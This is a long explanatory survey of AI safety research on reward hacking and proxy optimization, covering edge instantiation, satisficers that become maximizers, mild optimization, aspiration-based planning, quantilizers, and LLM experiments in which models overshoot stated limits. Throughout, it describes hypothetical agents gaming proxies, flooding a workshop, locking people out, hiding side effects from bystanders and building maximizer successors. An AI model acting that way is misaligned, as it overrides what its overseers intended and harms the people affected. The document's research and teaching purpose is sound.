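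Restricting the robot to policies that score almost as high as the maximum, or to policies with almost no randomness, does not help. Both sets still contain small continuous ranges of policies, and the same conclusion holds for any set that does. It does not hold for finite sets. Skalse and colleagues prove that, on a finite set, every true reward function has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it, although a designer still has to find that proxy.

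In the 100-hour example, output is an unhackable proxy if the agent may only choose fixed splits with at most 50 hours of output. Letting the agent also toss a coin between 0 and 50 hours is enough to make the proxy hackable. The coin toss averages 25 hours of output and a true value of 1,250, while a steady 24 hours scores slightly lower on the proxy but has a true value of 1,824.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict. It counts a policy with a low proxy score and a very high true value as a disagreement between the proxy and the true reward, even though an agent maximizing the proxy would be unlikely to find that policy. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. A hackable proxy can also have a harmless maximum. The robot rewarded for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, for example, will clean at least those two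 rooms. The theorem shows that almost every proxy misranks some policies, but it doesn't show whether optimization leads to them.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a definition from Laidlaw and colleagues that is closer to the original worry. A proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, such as ordinary behaviour, but maximizing it earns less true reward than that policy does. By this definition, the attic-and-bedroom proxy is not hackable when the reference policy is a robot that does nothing. The output proxy is still hackable if ordinary behaviour means spending 30 to 50 hours on output, because every such split is worth at least 2,100 and the maximizer's split is worth nothing.

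### When the error has a ceiling

Some imperfect proxies are provably safe to maximize. Suppose U and V are on the same scale, and write U(π) and V(π) for the average proxy score and true value under policy π. Suppose also that the two differ by at most ε for every available policy. Let π_V be the policy with the highest true value and π_U the one with the highest proxy score. Then:

V(π_V) ≤ U(π_V) + ε ≤ U(π_U) + ε

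U(π_U) + ε ≤ V(π_U) + 2ε

The maximizer therefore loses at most 2ε compared with the best policy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets out the argument, which applies the error bound twice and uses π_U's top proxy score once. The loss can reach 2ε. If the proxy gives a score of 55 to both a policy worth 60 and one worth 50, then ε is 5, and a maximizer that breaks the tie in favor of the worse policy loses 10.

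The bound requires a limit on the error for every policy the agent could choose, and tests cover only some of them. If output is multiplied by 50, the proxy and the true value are both 2,500 at 50 hours. A tester who looked only at splits with 40 to 50 hours of output would find errors of no more than 400, and might conclude that maximizing the proxy could lose at most 800 in true value. The actual loss is 2,500, because the maximizer chooses 100 hours, where the error is 5,000. A low average error is not enough either, because a maximizer can choose a rare option that the proxy badly overrates, as can happen in a search through all possible images for the best face.

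The same difficulty arises when an agent's goal is right but its model of the world is wrong. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, study agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, and derive a similar bound from the model's prediction errors. They note that a model can be exact about everything the agent has done and still be wrong about actions it has never tried. In their bound, errors also add up over the steps of a plan, so an error of 0.01 in the reward for each step can become an error of 10 over a thousand steps.

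A proxy's error can be small compared with the largest reward but large compared with the average reward any policy earns. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the agent passes through an intermediate state, where the true reward is −1, on the way to a final goal with a large reward M. Reaching the goal commits the agent to a very long wait in an ordinary state with no reward, so its average reward per step is far below M. A proxy that gives a reward of M/20 for being in the intermediate state is wrong by only about a twentieth of M. But under this proxy, the agent does better by staying in the intermediate state and collecting M/20 at every step than by going for the goal, and its true reward is then −1 at every step forever.

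### How far the general claim holds

Maximizing a proxy does not always go wrong. The 2ε bound rules out failure for proxies whose error is small enough everywhere, and in the x + r/2 example, even a proxy that omits something valuable has its maximum at the same point as the true goal. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise deny that every proxy becomes harmful or that stronger optimization always lowers the true value.

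The proofs that maximizing a proxy harms the goal behind it depend on certain conditions. A proxy that omits some goods leads to a loss if those goods compete with the others for the same resources, returns diminish, the goods can fall to low levels and the agent optimizes fully. Marklund and colleagues reach a harsher result without assuming that the proxy leaves out whole attributes. They call an outcome catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, which is no higher than what a policy chosen in complete ignorance could expect to achieve. They prove that a fully capable maximizer can avoid catastrophe only if its proxy contains a certain minimum of information about human preferences.

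That minimum grows with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome times the number of alternatives needed in case the first choices are impossible. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, identifying one takes about ten bits. If any particular outcome has only a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the designer needs roughly a million alternatives, and so millions of bits.

The proof assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. This is a severe restriction, because people who learn that one flooded house is bad can infer that another would be too. Marklund and colleagues offer a variant in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value, but the groups are still independent. They leave more realistic kinds of generalization to later work. A learned proxy that generalizes well might need far less information than the theorem implies.

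They also prove that a proxy with very little information can still be useful if the agent's optimization is limited. Some proxy and some degree of optimization pressure give a better result than is possible without the proxy's information, provided that some of the policies that look equally good in advance turn out better than others. They do not say how a designer would find the right degree. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the search look somewhat easier. It proves that, for a broad class of methods that gradually increase the pressure, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point, as in the 100-hour example.

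The most important claim for AI safety is that edge instantiation is the rule for the goals people would really set, and this is still a conjecture. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI told to make humans as safe as possible would drive human freedom to zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's conditions seem to fit this case quite well, since many ways of making people safer restrict what they may do, and freedom can fall very low. The conditions fit less well where the good left out of the proxy helps to produce what the proxy measures, or where people notice the loss in time to change the goal. No theorem shows which situation is more common, or whether a real agent would optimize hard enough to pass the point where the harm begins.

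## The flooded cauldron and the pink car: why capped goals do not stop an agent

Yudkowsky argued in *Edge instantiation* that an agent can go to extremes even when its goal includes a stopping point. Many tasks have a natural stopping point, such as a full cauldron or a painted car, and adding it to the goal is an obvious repair if a proxy does harm only when an agent pushes it too far.

### More water, then more certainty

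His example is based on the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and then cannot stop it. Someone tells an artificial agent to fill a cauldron, expecting it to add four buckets of water and shut down. The agent's utility rises with the amount of water in unbroken contact with the inside of the cauldron, so water that overflows still counts if it stays connected to the water inside. Four thousand buckets score higher than four, so the agent floods the workshop.

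The owner could forbid the agent to move more than 50 kilograms of material, only 10 more than the intended plan moves with ten-litre buckets. Within that limit, the agent can still build a small machine that builds further machines, which then flood the workshop. Yudkowsky called this pattern, in which a ban on one extreme plan leads to another, the "nearest unblocked strategy".

Another repair is to stop rewarding extra water. Suppose utility is 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 otherwise, so that a flood is worth no more than a full cauldron. The agent still maximizes expected utility, and it can't be certain that the cauldron is full and will stay full. A sensor might be faulty, or someone might scoop water out. If adding four buckets and shutting down succeeds 99.9% of the time, that plan has an expected utility of 0.999. If building copies of itself that keep refilling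 the cauldron would raise this to 0.9999, the agent prefers to build them.

The gain is only 0.0009, but nothing offsets it because the agent's utility function assigns no value to a dry floor. The encyclopedia entry *Mild optimization* makes the same point with an agent that has to paint one car pink. Turning all the matter it can reach into pink cars makes it very slightly more likely that at least one car is pink. More generally, according to the entry, an agent will use up all the energy there is if, for every plan, there is a better one that takes one more erg (a ten-millionth of a joule).

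That condition can fail, because a flood attracts attention, and an agent that people can still switch off may be more likely to succeed with just four buckets. But then the agent's weakness is what protects the workshop, and this protection fades as the agent becomes harder to stop.

A penalty on effort would also change the calculation. If every bucket reduced utility by 0.0001, ten extra buckets would lose more than the 0.0009 the agent could gain from them. But the penalty covers only what the owner thought to list. The agent could still make a full cauldron more certain in other ways without penalty, such as by locking everybody out of the workshop. Even with the reward for water capped, the goal still omits most of what the owner cares about, which is the situation Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied.

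### Accepting any plan that is good enough

An agent with a capped utility function is still a maximizer, since it looks for the plan most likely to reach the cap. A satisficer instead accepts any option that meets a set threshold. The term comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who used it to describe how people and animals make decisions. If a satisficer's threshold were a 95% chance of painting the car, it would have no reason to prefer a plan with a 99.99% chance to one with a 96% chance.

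Bostrom suggested designing AI systems this way but acknowledged a flaw. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues illustrate it in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016) with an agent that has to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9% chance of success. Satisficing works well if the agent thinks of an easy plan first. But if it first considers making as many paperclips as physically possible, that plan probably passes the threshold too, and the agent has no reason to look further.

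A threshold therefore permits moderate plans without excluding extreme ones, and the outcome depends on which acceptable plan the agent finds. Yudkowsky argued that this is a risk even if moderate plans are common, because most designs for an intelligent agent rank options at many steps, and taking the top-ranked option at just one of them can be enough to produce an extreme plan. Suppose the part of a satisficer that suggests plans tries to use as little disk space as possible. An instruction to keep pouring may take up less space than an instruction to pour four buckets, check the level and shut down safely. That part then suggests the plan that floods the room first, and the satisficer accepts it because it meets the threshold.

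The argument shows that a cautious rule at the final stage of a decision cannot guarantee caution overall. It does not show how often earlier steps would favour something harmful, because it is about what a design allows. A step that saves disk space might just as well favour a short and harmless plan.

### A satisficer that builds a maximizer

An agent that can change its own code, or build other agents, has a particularly simple way to meet a threshold. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, started from this inequality:

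E[U | some agent maximizes U] ≥ E[U | some agent satisfices U]

A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected U, while a satisficer sometimes makes a different one. Expected U is therefore at least as high with a maximizer, unless others penalize agents for being maximizers. Suppose a satisficer could reach its target by a complicated strategy. It could also turn itself into a maximizer and let the maximizer find the strategy, which is easier if rewriting its code is easy and working out the strategy is hard.

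In the discussion below Armstrong's post, a reader asked why a satisficer that was already doing well enough would bother to become a maximizer. Armstrong answered that staying a satisficer might not meet the threshold, whereas becoming a maximizer would. If staying as it was did meet the threshold, the agent would be content to do no work. This supports a weaker claim than the post's title makes, namely that a satisficer often has no objection to becoming a maximizer but need not prefer it.

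Another reader, BruceyB, supplied a case in which a satisficer does have to become a maximizer to meet its target. Sally wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips from a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those, she gets 10. As a satisficer, Sally knows that she would accept the 9, so her expected prize is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. If she turns herself into a maximizer before the toss, she will refuse the 9 and take the 10, which raises her expected prize to (8 + 10)/2 = 9 and meets her target.

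Sally could also reach 9 without rewriting anything, by choosing a complete strategy at the start and sticking to it. But the only strategy that meets her target is the one a maximizer would follow, so she would still act like a maximizer.

Some readers objected that Armstrong had defined satisficing badly. In his version, the threshold applies to an average, so an agent with a target of 9 meets it once it is 90% sure of having made ten paperclips. It would also accept a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, since the average is 10. One reader found it more natural to cap the value of each outcome at 9 before taking the average, which makes that gamble almost worthless. Another wanted to build the threshold into the utility function, so that the agent gains nothing from more than 9 expected paperclips. Armstrong replied that an agent that maximizes a capped utility function is already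 a maximizer, so the disagreement was about words. The cauldron agent that pursues a 99.99% chance of success is a maximizer of this kind.

### Approving of itself, and of nothing else

Satisficers are not reflectively stable, a term Yudkowsky introduced in *Reflective stability*. An agent's way of deciding is reflectively consistent if the agent would approve of building a successor that decides the same way, and reflectively stable if it would approve only of such successors. A satisficer can approve of another satisficer, because the successor will probably do well enough. It can approve of a maximizer for the same reason, so satisficing is consistent but not stable. An ordinary paperclip maximizer's goal is stable, because a successor that wanted something else would make fewer paperclips.

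Sally's case suggests that satisficing sometimes fails even the weaker test, since another satisficer in her place would miss the target. Armstrong drew this conclusion in *not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017).

Stability matters because any proof or test of a cautious agent applies to that agent as it is now. If the agent may replace its caution with something else, the proof is little guide to what it will do later. Stability is not good in itself, as the paperclip maximizer shows. An agent can also replace its caution without fully rewriting itself. *Mild optimization* gives the example of a thermostat, a small device that forces part of its surroundings towards one temperature. An agent that builds many such devices adds optimization to the world without changing its own code. Similarly, a clever enough person who dislikes hard work might build an AI to do it for them, because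 building it takes only a limited amount of effort.

### The routes out

*Edge instantiation* lists four ways to avoid the problem. Designers could give an agent a goal that covers everything people value, so that it has no reason to sacrifice anything they care about. They could limit how hard the agent optimizes, at every step of its thinking. They could make it avoid large effects on the world. Or they could find some other way around the problem of specifying what is valuable.

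Full coverage would solve the problem directly, but it requires a complete description of human values, which Yudkowsky thought no short formula could provide. Limited optimization requires less, but it would leave the agent's instructions ambiguous, which Yudkowsky considered a severe problem. The agent would, however, no longer search for the strangest interpretation of them.

Low impact is hard to define. Taylor and colleagues describe a proposal to measure a plan's impact by comparing the future under that plan with the future if the agent follows a fixed "null" policy instead. Suppose the agent has to build a house for its operator. Living in the house will change the operator's life for years, which counts as impact, so the agent might get a better score by building the house and keeping the operator out of it. A low-impact rule also does not prevent strange results that barely affect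 the world. An agent that has learned what a screwdriver is from 10,000 examples might make an extremely tiny one because it is cheaper.

Yudkowsky did not think a project could avoid edge instantiation just by knowing about it. His own institute, MIRI, knew about it and had no solution. He also warned that developers who patch a weak system's mild failures may wrongly believe that the general problem is under control.

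### Mild optimization as a research problem

Limited optimization became a research topic under the name "mild optimization", one of the eight topics in the 2016 agenda by Taylor and colleagues. They ask how to build systems that "try as hard as necessary but no harder", and add two cases to the familiar agent that makes as many paperclips as it can. One agent must make exactly 1,000 paperclips, and uses every resource it has to make sure that it made 1,000 and that its sensors were working. Another is told to limit its side effects, and goes to enormous lengths to stop bystanders from noticing it.

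Many AI systems of the time were mild because they were weak, and Taylor and colleagues expected this to become less true as systems improved. They found a few cases in ordinary engineering where developers limit optimization on purpose. Developers often stop training a model early because fitting the training data too closely makes it do worse on new data. Makers of computer games limit how many moves ahead an artificial opponent can search because their real aim, an enjoyable contest for the player, is hard to write down as a score. Neither technique offers a general measure of how hard a system is optimizing, and without one it is hard to penalize a system for optimizing too hard.

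Taylor and colleagues suggest several lines of research. One is to penalize displays of intelligence in a way that makes the agent finish its task quickly and with few resources, instead of just acting stupidly. Another is to extend the quantilizer, which picks at random among the better options. They also propose building environments like classic Atari games, with glitches that an agent could exploit through a clever sequence of moves, and looking for methods that earn a high score without using the glitches. Later experiments on quantilizers took up this idea.

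*Mild optimization* is less hopeful about experiments of this kind. It treats reflective stability as the central difficulty, because replacing a mild agent with a maximizer may be a low-effort way to get the job done. Machine-learning systems of the time rarely had the chance to do this, and a toy problem can't represent it well. The entry therefore expects more from mathematical analysis of idealized agents with unlimited computing power. A game with planted glitches can show whether an agent exploits a flawed score, but probably not whether it would build another agent to do so.

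The problem would be much easier if researchers could prevent agents from modifying themselves or acquiring more computing power. Taylor and colleagues point out that developers might then adjust a system's capabilities until its results were good enough, without worrying that it would make itself stronger.

### Why mildness needs company

Nobody in this literature proposed mild optimization as enough on its own. The entry on mild optimization combines it with a small, clearly achievable task and a low-impact rule, because each of the three fails alone in a way the others might prevent.

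An agent with the small task of making one car pink may go to great lengths to make sure the car is pink if the agent is not mild. An agent that has a low-impact rule but is not mild tries to push its impact as close to zero as it can, so its impact measure becomes another proxy with subtle flaws it can exploit. A mild agent with an open-ended goal may find a lazy plan that still covers the galaxy in pink cars. *Mild optimization* suggests that an agent that combines a small task, low impact and mildness seems much more likely to paint the car and stop.

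Mildness would help here by putting less strain on the other parts. An impact measure with a small flaw may work well enough when the agent only wants a low score, but fail when it searches for the lowest possible score. The entry still warns designers not to leave a known flaw in the impact measure because they expect mildness to compensate for it. They should try to make each part safe by itself, then design the rest of the system as if that part might fail.

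### Aiming for a range

A different reply is to give the agent an upper limit as well as a lower one. Armstrong's 2017 post described a "doubly-bounded satisficer", which aims to keep its expected utility between two bounds. Such an agent will not usually turn itself into a maximizer of that utility, because the maximizer would overshoot the upper bound. Armstrong said the design was not directly useful for anything. The design also does not rule out other kinds of maximizers, since the agent could build a machine that maximizes the chance of landing between the bounds.

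*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and colleagues, 2024) turned a similar idea into a planning method. The user specifies an "aspiration", which is a set of acceptable averages for one or more quantities. For example, a shopper might want ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most a euro each. The agent doesn't try to maximize any of these quantities, and it never combines them into a single score.

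To see how the method works with one quantity, suppose a robot makes two trips to a well, carrying 0, 2 or 10 buckets each time, and its aspiration is an average total of 3 to 5 buckets. It first works out that it could achieve any average total from 0 to 20. Then it picks a candidate action for the first trip, by whatever method its designers like. If it picks 2 buckets, it could still achieve any average total from 2 to 12. This includes the whole target range, so the robot carries 2 buckets and aims for an average of 1 to 3 on the second trip.

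On the second trip, 2 buckets would do. But suppose the candidate is 0 buckets, which falls short. The robot then pairs it with a larger load and chooses between them at random, with odds that bring the average into the range. The average is 1 if the robot carries 0 or 2 buckets with equal probability, and also if it carries 0 buckets with 90% probability and 10 buckets with 10% probability.

Dima and colleagues prove that their method always meets an achievable aspiration if the agent has a correct model of its environment, the environment has finitely many states and actions, and the agent never returns to a state it has left. The planning work grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states. When the method handles several quantities at once, however, they could not prove how long one preparatory step takes and relied on numerical experiments. The proof covers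 only the average, and in the last version of the bucket example, one run in ten ends with 12 buckets, about three times what the owner wanted.

One remedy they suggest is to prefer actions whose results vary little. Another is to define the aspiration by the probabilities of particular events. The owner of the cauldron could ask for at least a 99% chance that it is full and at most a 0.1% chance of a flood. This limits the risk of a flood only because the owner foresaw it.

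Yudkowsky's warning about maximizing steps also applies to some extent. The simplest version of the method determines what is achievable by calculating the policies with the lowest and highest possible averages. The agent does not aim to follow the highest one, but it may take an action from that policy as the higher option in a random pair.

An agent of this kind usually has many ways to meet its aspiration, and Dima and colleagues want to use that freedom to make it safer. For instance, the agent could favour actions close to what people normally do, or avoid situations from which a malfunction could make the world very unpredictable. They advise against maximizing any of these safety measures, since that would bring back the problem they want to avoid. Instead, the agent should be more likely, but not certain, to choose an action with a better safety score.

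They present the design as a possible ingredient of a safe system and do not claim it is sufficient. A limited goal can still conflict with what people want. For example, an agent that has to make exactly a trillion paperclips might expect people to interfere and try to stop them. Heitzig answers that the system should refuse such a task, which requires a separate way to recognize it.

### When language models have to hold a level steady

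The arguments so far concern agents that pursue the goal they were given. Whether a trained system will respect a limit in its goal is a separate question. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested this with two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on four simple tasks, with ten runs of 100 steps each. At every step the model received the current numbers and its reward, and replied with the amounts to consume or harvest.

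In one task, each model had to keep a single bodily level near a target while random changes pushed it up and down. Both models mostly succeeded, and did nothing when the level was already high enough. Another task had two independent levels, each with a target of 100. The reward fell if either level went too high or too low, but according to its instructions, the model would lose no reward within a certain range.

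Here both models sometimes pushed one level far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini managed well at first. From about step 31 it consumed 15 units of the second resource, then 20, then 25, and kept raising the amount by five with only minor interruptions. By step 99 it was consuming 325 units at a time, and it finished 10,978 units above the target. In another run, it kept both levels close to their targets for about 40 steps, then began to overconsume and ended 227 units too high.

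A third task had no upper limit, but each additional unit of a resource brought less reward than the one before. The model could harvest ten units per step, so the best strategy was to divide them roughly equally between two resources. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku finished with 1,076 units of one and 154 of the other. GPT-4o mini finished one run with 125 and 1,105, even though the instructions said that balance was beneficial. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that this hint generally improved results. They also report that some runs went well to the end, but that a model that had gone wrong usually did not recover.

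In the remaining task, the models harvested potatoes that regrew more slowly when fewer were left. Claude 3.5 Haiku took somewhat too many, and GPT-4o mini took too few.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to a runaway optimizer, but the comparison holds only for the outward behaviour. Overconsumption lost the model reward at every step, so an agent that maximized its reward would have stopped. In the cauldron example, by contrast, flooding scores higher. One possible explanation they consider is that a model increasingly copies its own recent actions. This fits the accelerating run well, since a text predictor might simply continue a sequence like 15, 20, 25. They also suggest that training may give models a general habit of maximizing, but the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

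The paper is good evidence that describing a limit to a model does not guarantee that the model will keep to it over many steps. But it shows selected runs and gives no overall failure rates, and both models are much weaker than the leading models of 2026, so we can't infer much from it about how common the problem is now.

### A capped reward with a shortcut

A later experiment built the cap into training. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents on a simple grid game where they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Each agent earned a reward for finishing and also had three artificial needs, which it could relieve by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew slowly. The agent's "drive" was the sum of the squares of its needs, so it started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The agent earned reward at each step for any fall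 in the drive.

Over a whole game, these rewards add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so no strategy can earn more than 0.75 from its needs. Metoyer then gave some agents a button that reset all three needs to zero. The best strategy was still to finish the game. An agent that pressed the button all day and never finished would earn at most 0.75, while one that pressed it once or twice and then finished could earn at least 1.46 on each of the 200 layouts he checked.

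The trained agents did not find it. With the button, they learned to finish the game in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second game, they learned to finish in 0 of 20 runs with the button and 20 of 20 without it. The behaviour of the agents with the button stayed close to random, and they did not become fixated on pressing it. The cap limited what they could gain from the shortcut, but the shortcut still prevented the training from working.

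Penalizing the agents for each press helped if the penalty was large enough. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, they learned the first game in 3 of 20 runs, and with 0.1 they learned it in every run. Metoyer could set that penalty because he had built the button and knew where the shortcut was.

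## The quantilizer: choosing at random among the better options

A satisficer may accept an extreme plan because it accepts anything above its threshold. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a design that limits the chance of choosing an extreme plan. Her quantilizer starts with actions people might ordinarily take and picks at random among those that score best.

### The rule

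A quantilizer needs a proxy, a base distribution and a fraction q between 0 and 1. The base distribution, written γ, gives every available action a probability, and the quantilizer's designers must trust it to be safe on average. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, suggests weighting each action by how likely a human is to perform it.

The agent ranks the actions by expected proxy score. Starting from the top, it adds up their base probabilities γ(a) until the total reaches q. It then draws one action at random from this top slice, choosing action a with probability γ(a)/q. If the last action would take the total past q, only the part of its base probability needed to reach q counts.

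Suppose that people asked to clean a floor sweep it 70% of the time, vacuum it 25% and mop it 5%, and that mopping scores best and sweeping worst. The top 10% of this distribution contains all of the mopping (5%) and a fifth of the vacuuming (another 5%). A 10% quantilizer samples from that top 10%, so it mops half the time and vacuums the other half.

A 10% quantilizer chooses from the best actions that together make up 10% of the base distribution's probability, not from the top tenth of a list of actions, where a bizarre plan would count as much as a common one. At q = 100%, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, it behaves more like a maximizer, but it never takes an action that has zero probability under the base distribution.

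### A plan that crashes the market

Taylor's paper opens with a maximizer told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Suppose a human trader's plans usually earn between $0 and $100,000, with every amount in that range equally likely, but one plan in 10,000 earns $1 million by crashing the market. The proxy is profit. The true objective also counts the damage to everyone else, which makes the crash plan worth −$5 million. For all other plans, the proxy and the true value are equal.

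| Agent | Chance of a crash | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution (q = 100%) | 0.01% | $50,100 | $49,500 |
| 10% quantilizer | 0.1% | $95,900 | $89,900 |
| 1% quantilizer | 1% | $108,500 | $48,500 |
| 0.1% quantilizer | 10% | $190,000 | −$410,000 |
| 0.01% quantilizer, or a maximizer | 100% | $1,000,000 | −$5,000,000 |

The crash plan has the highest score, so it is always in the top slice. A 1% quantilizer chooses it with probability 0.0001/0.01, or 1%. This is the maximum, because the crash plan would fall below the cut-off if enough harmless plans scored higher. At q = 0.01%, the slice contains only the crash plan, so the agent crashes the market every time.

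The proxy score rises with each row of the table, while the true value peaks near q = 10%. The 1% quantilizer does slightly worse than the trader it imitates, because its 1% chance of losing $5 million slightly outweighs the gains from its better plans. Marklund and colleagues call their similar result about limited optimization "Goldilocks' Law".

### Why hidden costs grow at most 1/q times

Let c(a) be the hidden cost of an action, meaning any harm that the proxy leaves out. Nobody needs to know what it is, but it must never be negative. Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. Since Q(a) is never more than γ(a)/q,

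E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q) c(a) = E_γ[c]/q

The quantilizer's average hidden cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The limit is 10 times for a 10% quantilizer and 100 times for a 1% quantilizer.

In the trading example, the crash plan has a hidden cost of $6 million, the difference between its proxy score and its true value. The trader chooses it one time in 10,000, so the base distribution's average hidden cost is $600. The gap between the last two columns of the table starts at $600 and grows tenfold with each row. This gap equals the theorem's upper bound because the top-scoring plan has all of the hidden cost.

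The limit holds even if nobody has identified the harmful actions, which makes it relevant to unforeseen maxima. Demski and Garrabrant compare the idea to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The picker will very likely get a good one without inspecting any.

Taylor also proved that no rule with the same protection can score higher on the proxy. To guarantee an average hidden cost of at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, whatever the hidden costs are, a rule cannot make any action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does. If it did, and that action carried all of the hidden cost, the rule would exceed the limit.

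Each action a can therefore have probability at most γ(a)/q. To score as high as possible, the rule should give the best action its maximum probability, then do the same for the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. That happens when the base probabilities of the chosen actions add up to q, so this rule is the quantilizer.

The proof also shows why the agent must choose at random. An agent that always takes the same action gives that action a probability of 1. If a person would take it one time in a million, its hidden harm could be a million times the base distribution's average, however sensible the action looks.

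### An opponent who decides where the proxy is wrong

*Mild optimization* also interprets a quantilizer as an agent that maximizes expected utility while an adversary can make some outcomes arbitrarily bad. The adversary's only restriction is that it cannot make what would happen anyway too bad on average.

To make this precise, suppose the designers know only that the proxy is wrong by at most k on average over the base distribution. An imaginary opponent then chooses the true objective to hurt the agent as much as possible within that limit. The opponent won't waste any of the permitted error on making an action better than it looks. He will put all of it on the action whose probability the agent has raised most, relative to the base distribution. If the agent follows a rule P, the true value it can count on is

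E_P[U] − k × (the largest value of P(a)/γ(a))

For a quantilizer this is at least E_Q[U] − k/q. In the trading example k is $600, and the last column of the table equals this guaranteed value because an opponent would have put the error in the crash plan. Designers who knew k could use the formula to choose q. The best q is about 10% when k is $600, and would be about a third if k were $6,000. If even the best q guaranteed less than doing nothing, the agent should do nothing.

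In 2023 Alex Altair asked why a quantilizer does not also exclude the very top of the ranking, where a high score is most suspicious. Without the top 0.01%, the trading agent would never cause a crash. But this helps only if the designers know the errors are at the top. The opponent in Taylor's setting can put them anywhere, so excluding the best-scoring plans would lower the proxy score without improving the guarantee. If the proxy's accuracy falls off faster than Taylor's setting assumes, excluding the top is sometimes better.

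### Where to put the cut-off

Designers rarely know k. Demski and Garrabrant describe choosing an acceptable average error r and setting q to k/r. If k is $600 and r is $6,000, q is 10%. But they ask how anyone would estimate k or choose r in practice. They also worry that raising r seems to improve performance "until (possibly sudden) failure". The trading firm would see its profits rise with each row of the table. A 0.1% quantilizer would earn it nearly $100,000 in nine attempts out of ten, with no sign of trouble.

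Jeremy Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) ties the amount of optimization to how much the designers know about the proxy. The agent maximizes the value it can guarantee given that knowledge, so it optimizes harder as the knowledge improves. The designers are then no longer tempted to adjust q by hand, but the method is only as good as their estimate of the proxy's accuracy.

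In 2017 Armstrong drew several cases in which a quantilizer's cut-off is in the wrong place. In the favourable cases, many actions are mediocre and harmless, fewer are good and harmless, and very few score highest but do great harm. A quantilizer that samples from too large a top fraction mostly chooses mediocre actions, while one that samples from too small a fraction chooses only harmful ones. Armstrong also drew a case in which every action with a high proxy score is harmful. The only fraction that works there is one large enough to include low-scoring actions, and he blamed the choice of proxy.

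He suggested an alternative that chooses among all actions scoring within some percentage of the maximum. This excludes mediocre actions, but he noted that it is more likely to leave only harmful ones to choose from. In the trading example, only the crash plan scores within 10% of the $1 million maximum, so the modified agent would always choose it.

His other suggestion was to arrange the task so that a safe plan can come close to the maximum. For example, designers could ask for one paperclip, cap the utility at one, and leave the agent some steel and the machinery to melt and stretch it. People can be fairly confident that a safe plan exists, because they can see how they would make the paperclip themselves. If one such plan exists, there are probably many similar ones, so a random choice among high-scoring plans has a good chance of picking a safe one. The approach is less promising for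 tasks that people do not know how to do.

### Why a quantilizer need not build a maximizer

A satisficer may turn itself into a maximizer because this is an easy way to meet its threshold. MIRI points out that the same reasoning does not apply to a quantilizer, since maximizing is not necessarily an effective way to quantilize. The 1/q limit also applies to building a maximizer, as it does to any other action. If a person with the same task would build a maximizer once in a million attempts, a 1% quantilizer will do so at most once in 10,000, even if it is certain that the maximizer would earn the highest possible score.

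The protection depends entirely on the base distribution. Suppose the distribution is based on the behaviour of programmers, and one programmer in 200 would respond to the task with software that searches for the highest-scoring plan and carries it out. If this response scores higher than all the others, a 1% quantilizer will choose it half the time.

*Mild optimization* treats the quantilizer as possible progress towards a reflectively stable mild agent, because a quantilizer does not consider becoming a maximizer as good as remaining a quantilizer. Demski and Garrabrant are less hopeful, because they think a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its way of deciding when it improves itself or builds another agent.

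These assessments are compatible. The 1/q limit makes any unusual successor unlikely, including an unusually dangerous one. But it doesn't favour a successor that is also a quantilizer, and if the base distribution comes from human behaviour, building a quantilizer is itself unusual, so the limit makes that unlikely too.

### Finding a safe base distribution

MIRI warned from the start that quantilizing is no "magic bullet" and depends strongly on the choice of base distribution. Human behaviour is the usual suggestion, but the designers would need a way to sample from it, such as training a generative model, which produces outputs like the examples in its training data. That model must also be safe on average, including in its rare outputs, which are hard to test for.

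A safe distribution is of little use if it contains almost no good solutions. Suppose someone asks a quantilizer for a plan to cure cancer, and one human plan in a billion would work. A 1% quantilizer would pick a working plan at most once in ten million attempts. To find one reliably, it would need a q of about one in a billion, and its expected hidden harm could then be a billion times that of the base distribution.

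The outcome therefore depends on how common good plans are compared with harmful plans that score at least as well. If the base probability is one in 1,000 for the good plans and one in a million for the harmful ones, a 0.1% quantilizer will usually choose a good plan and choose a harmful one about once in 1,000 attempts. If both probabilities are one in a million, no value of q makes a good plan more likely than a harmful one. MIRI's announcement mentions a perverse strategy of reducing cancer by increasing the rate of some other fatal disease. A human base distribution would make this strategy very unlikely, but it could also make a brilliant cure very unlikely.

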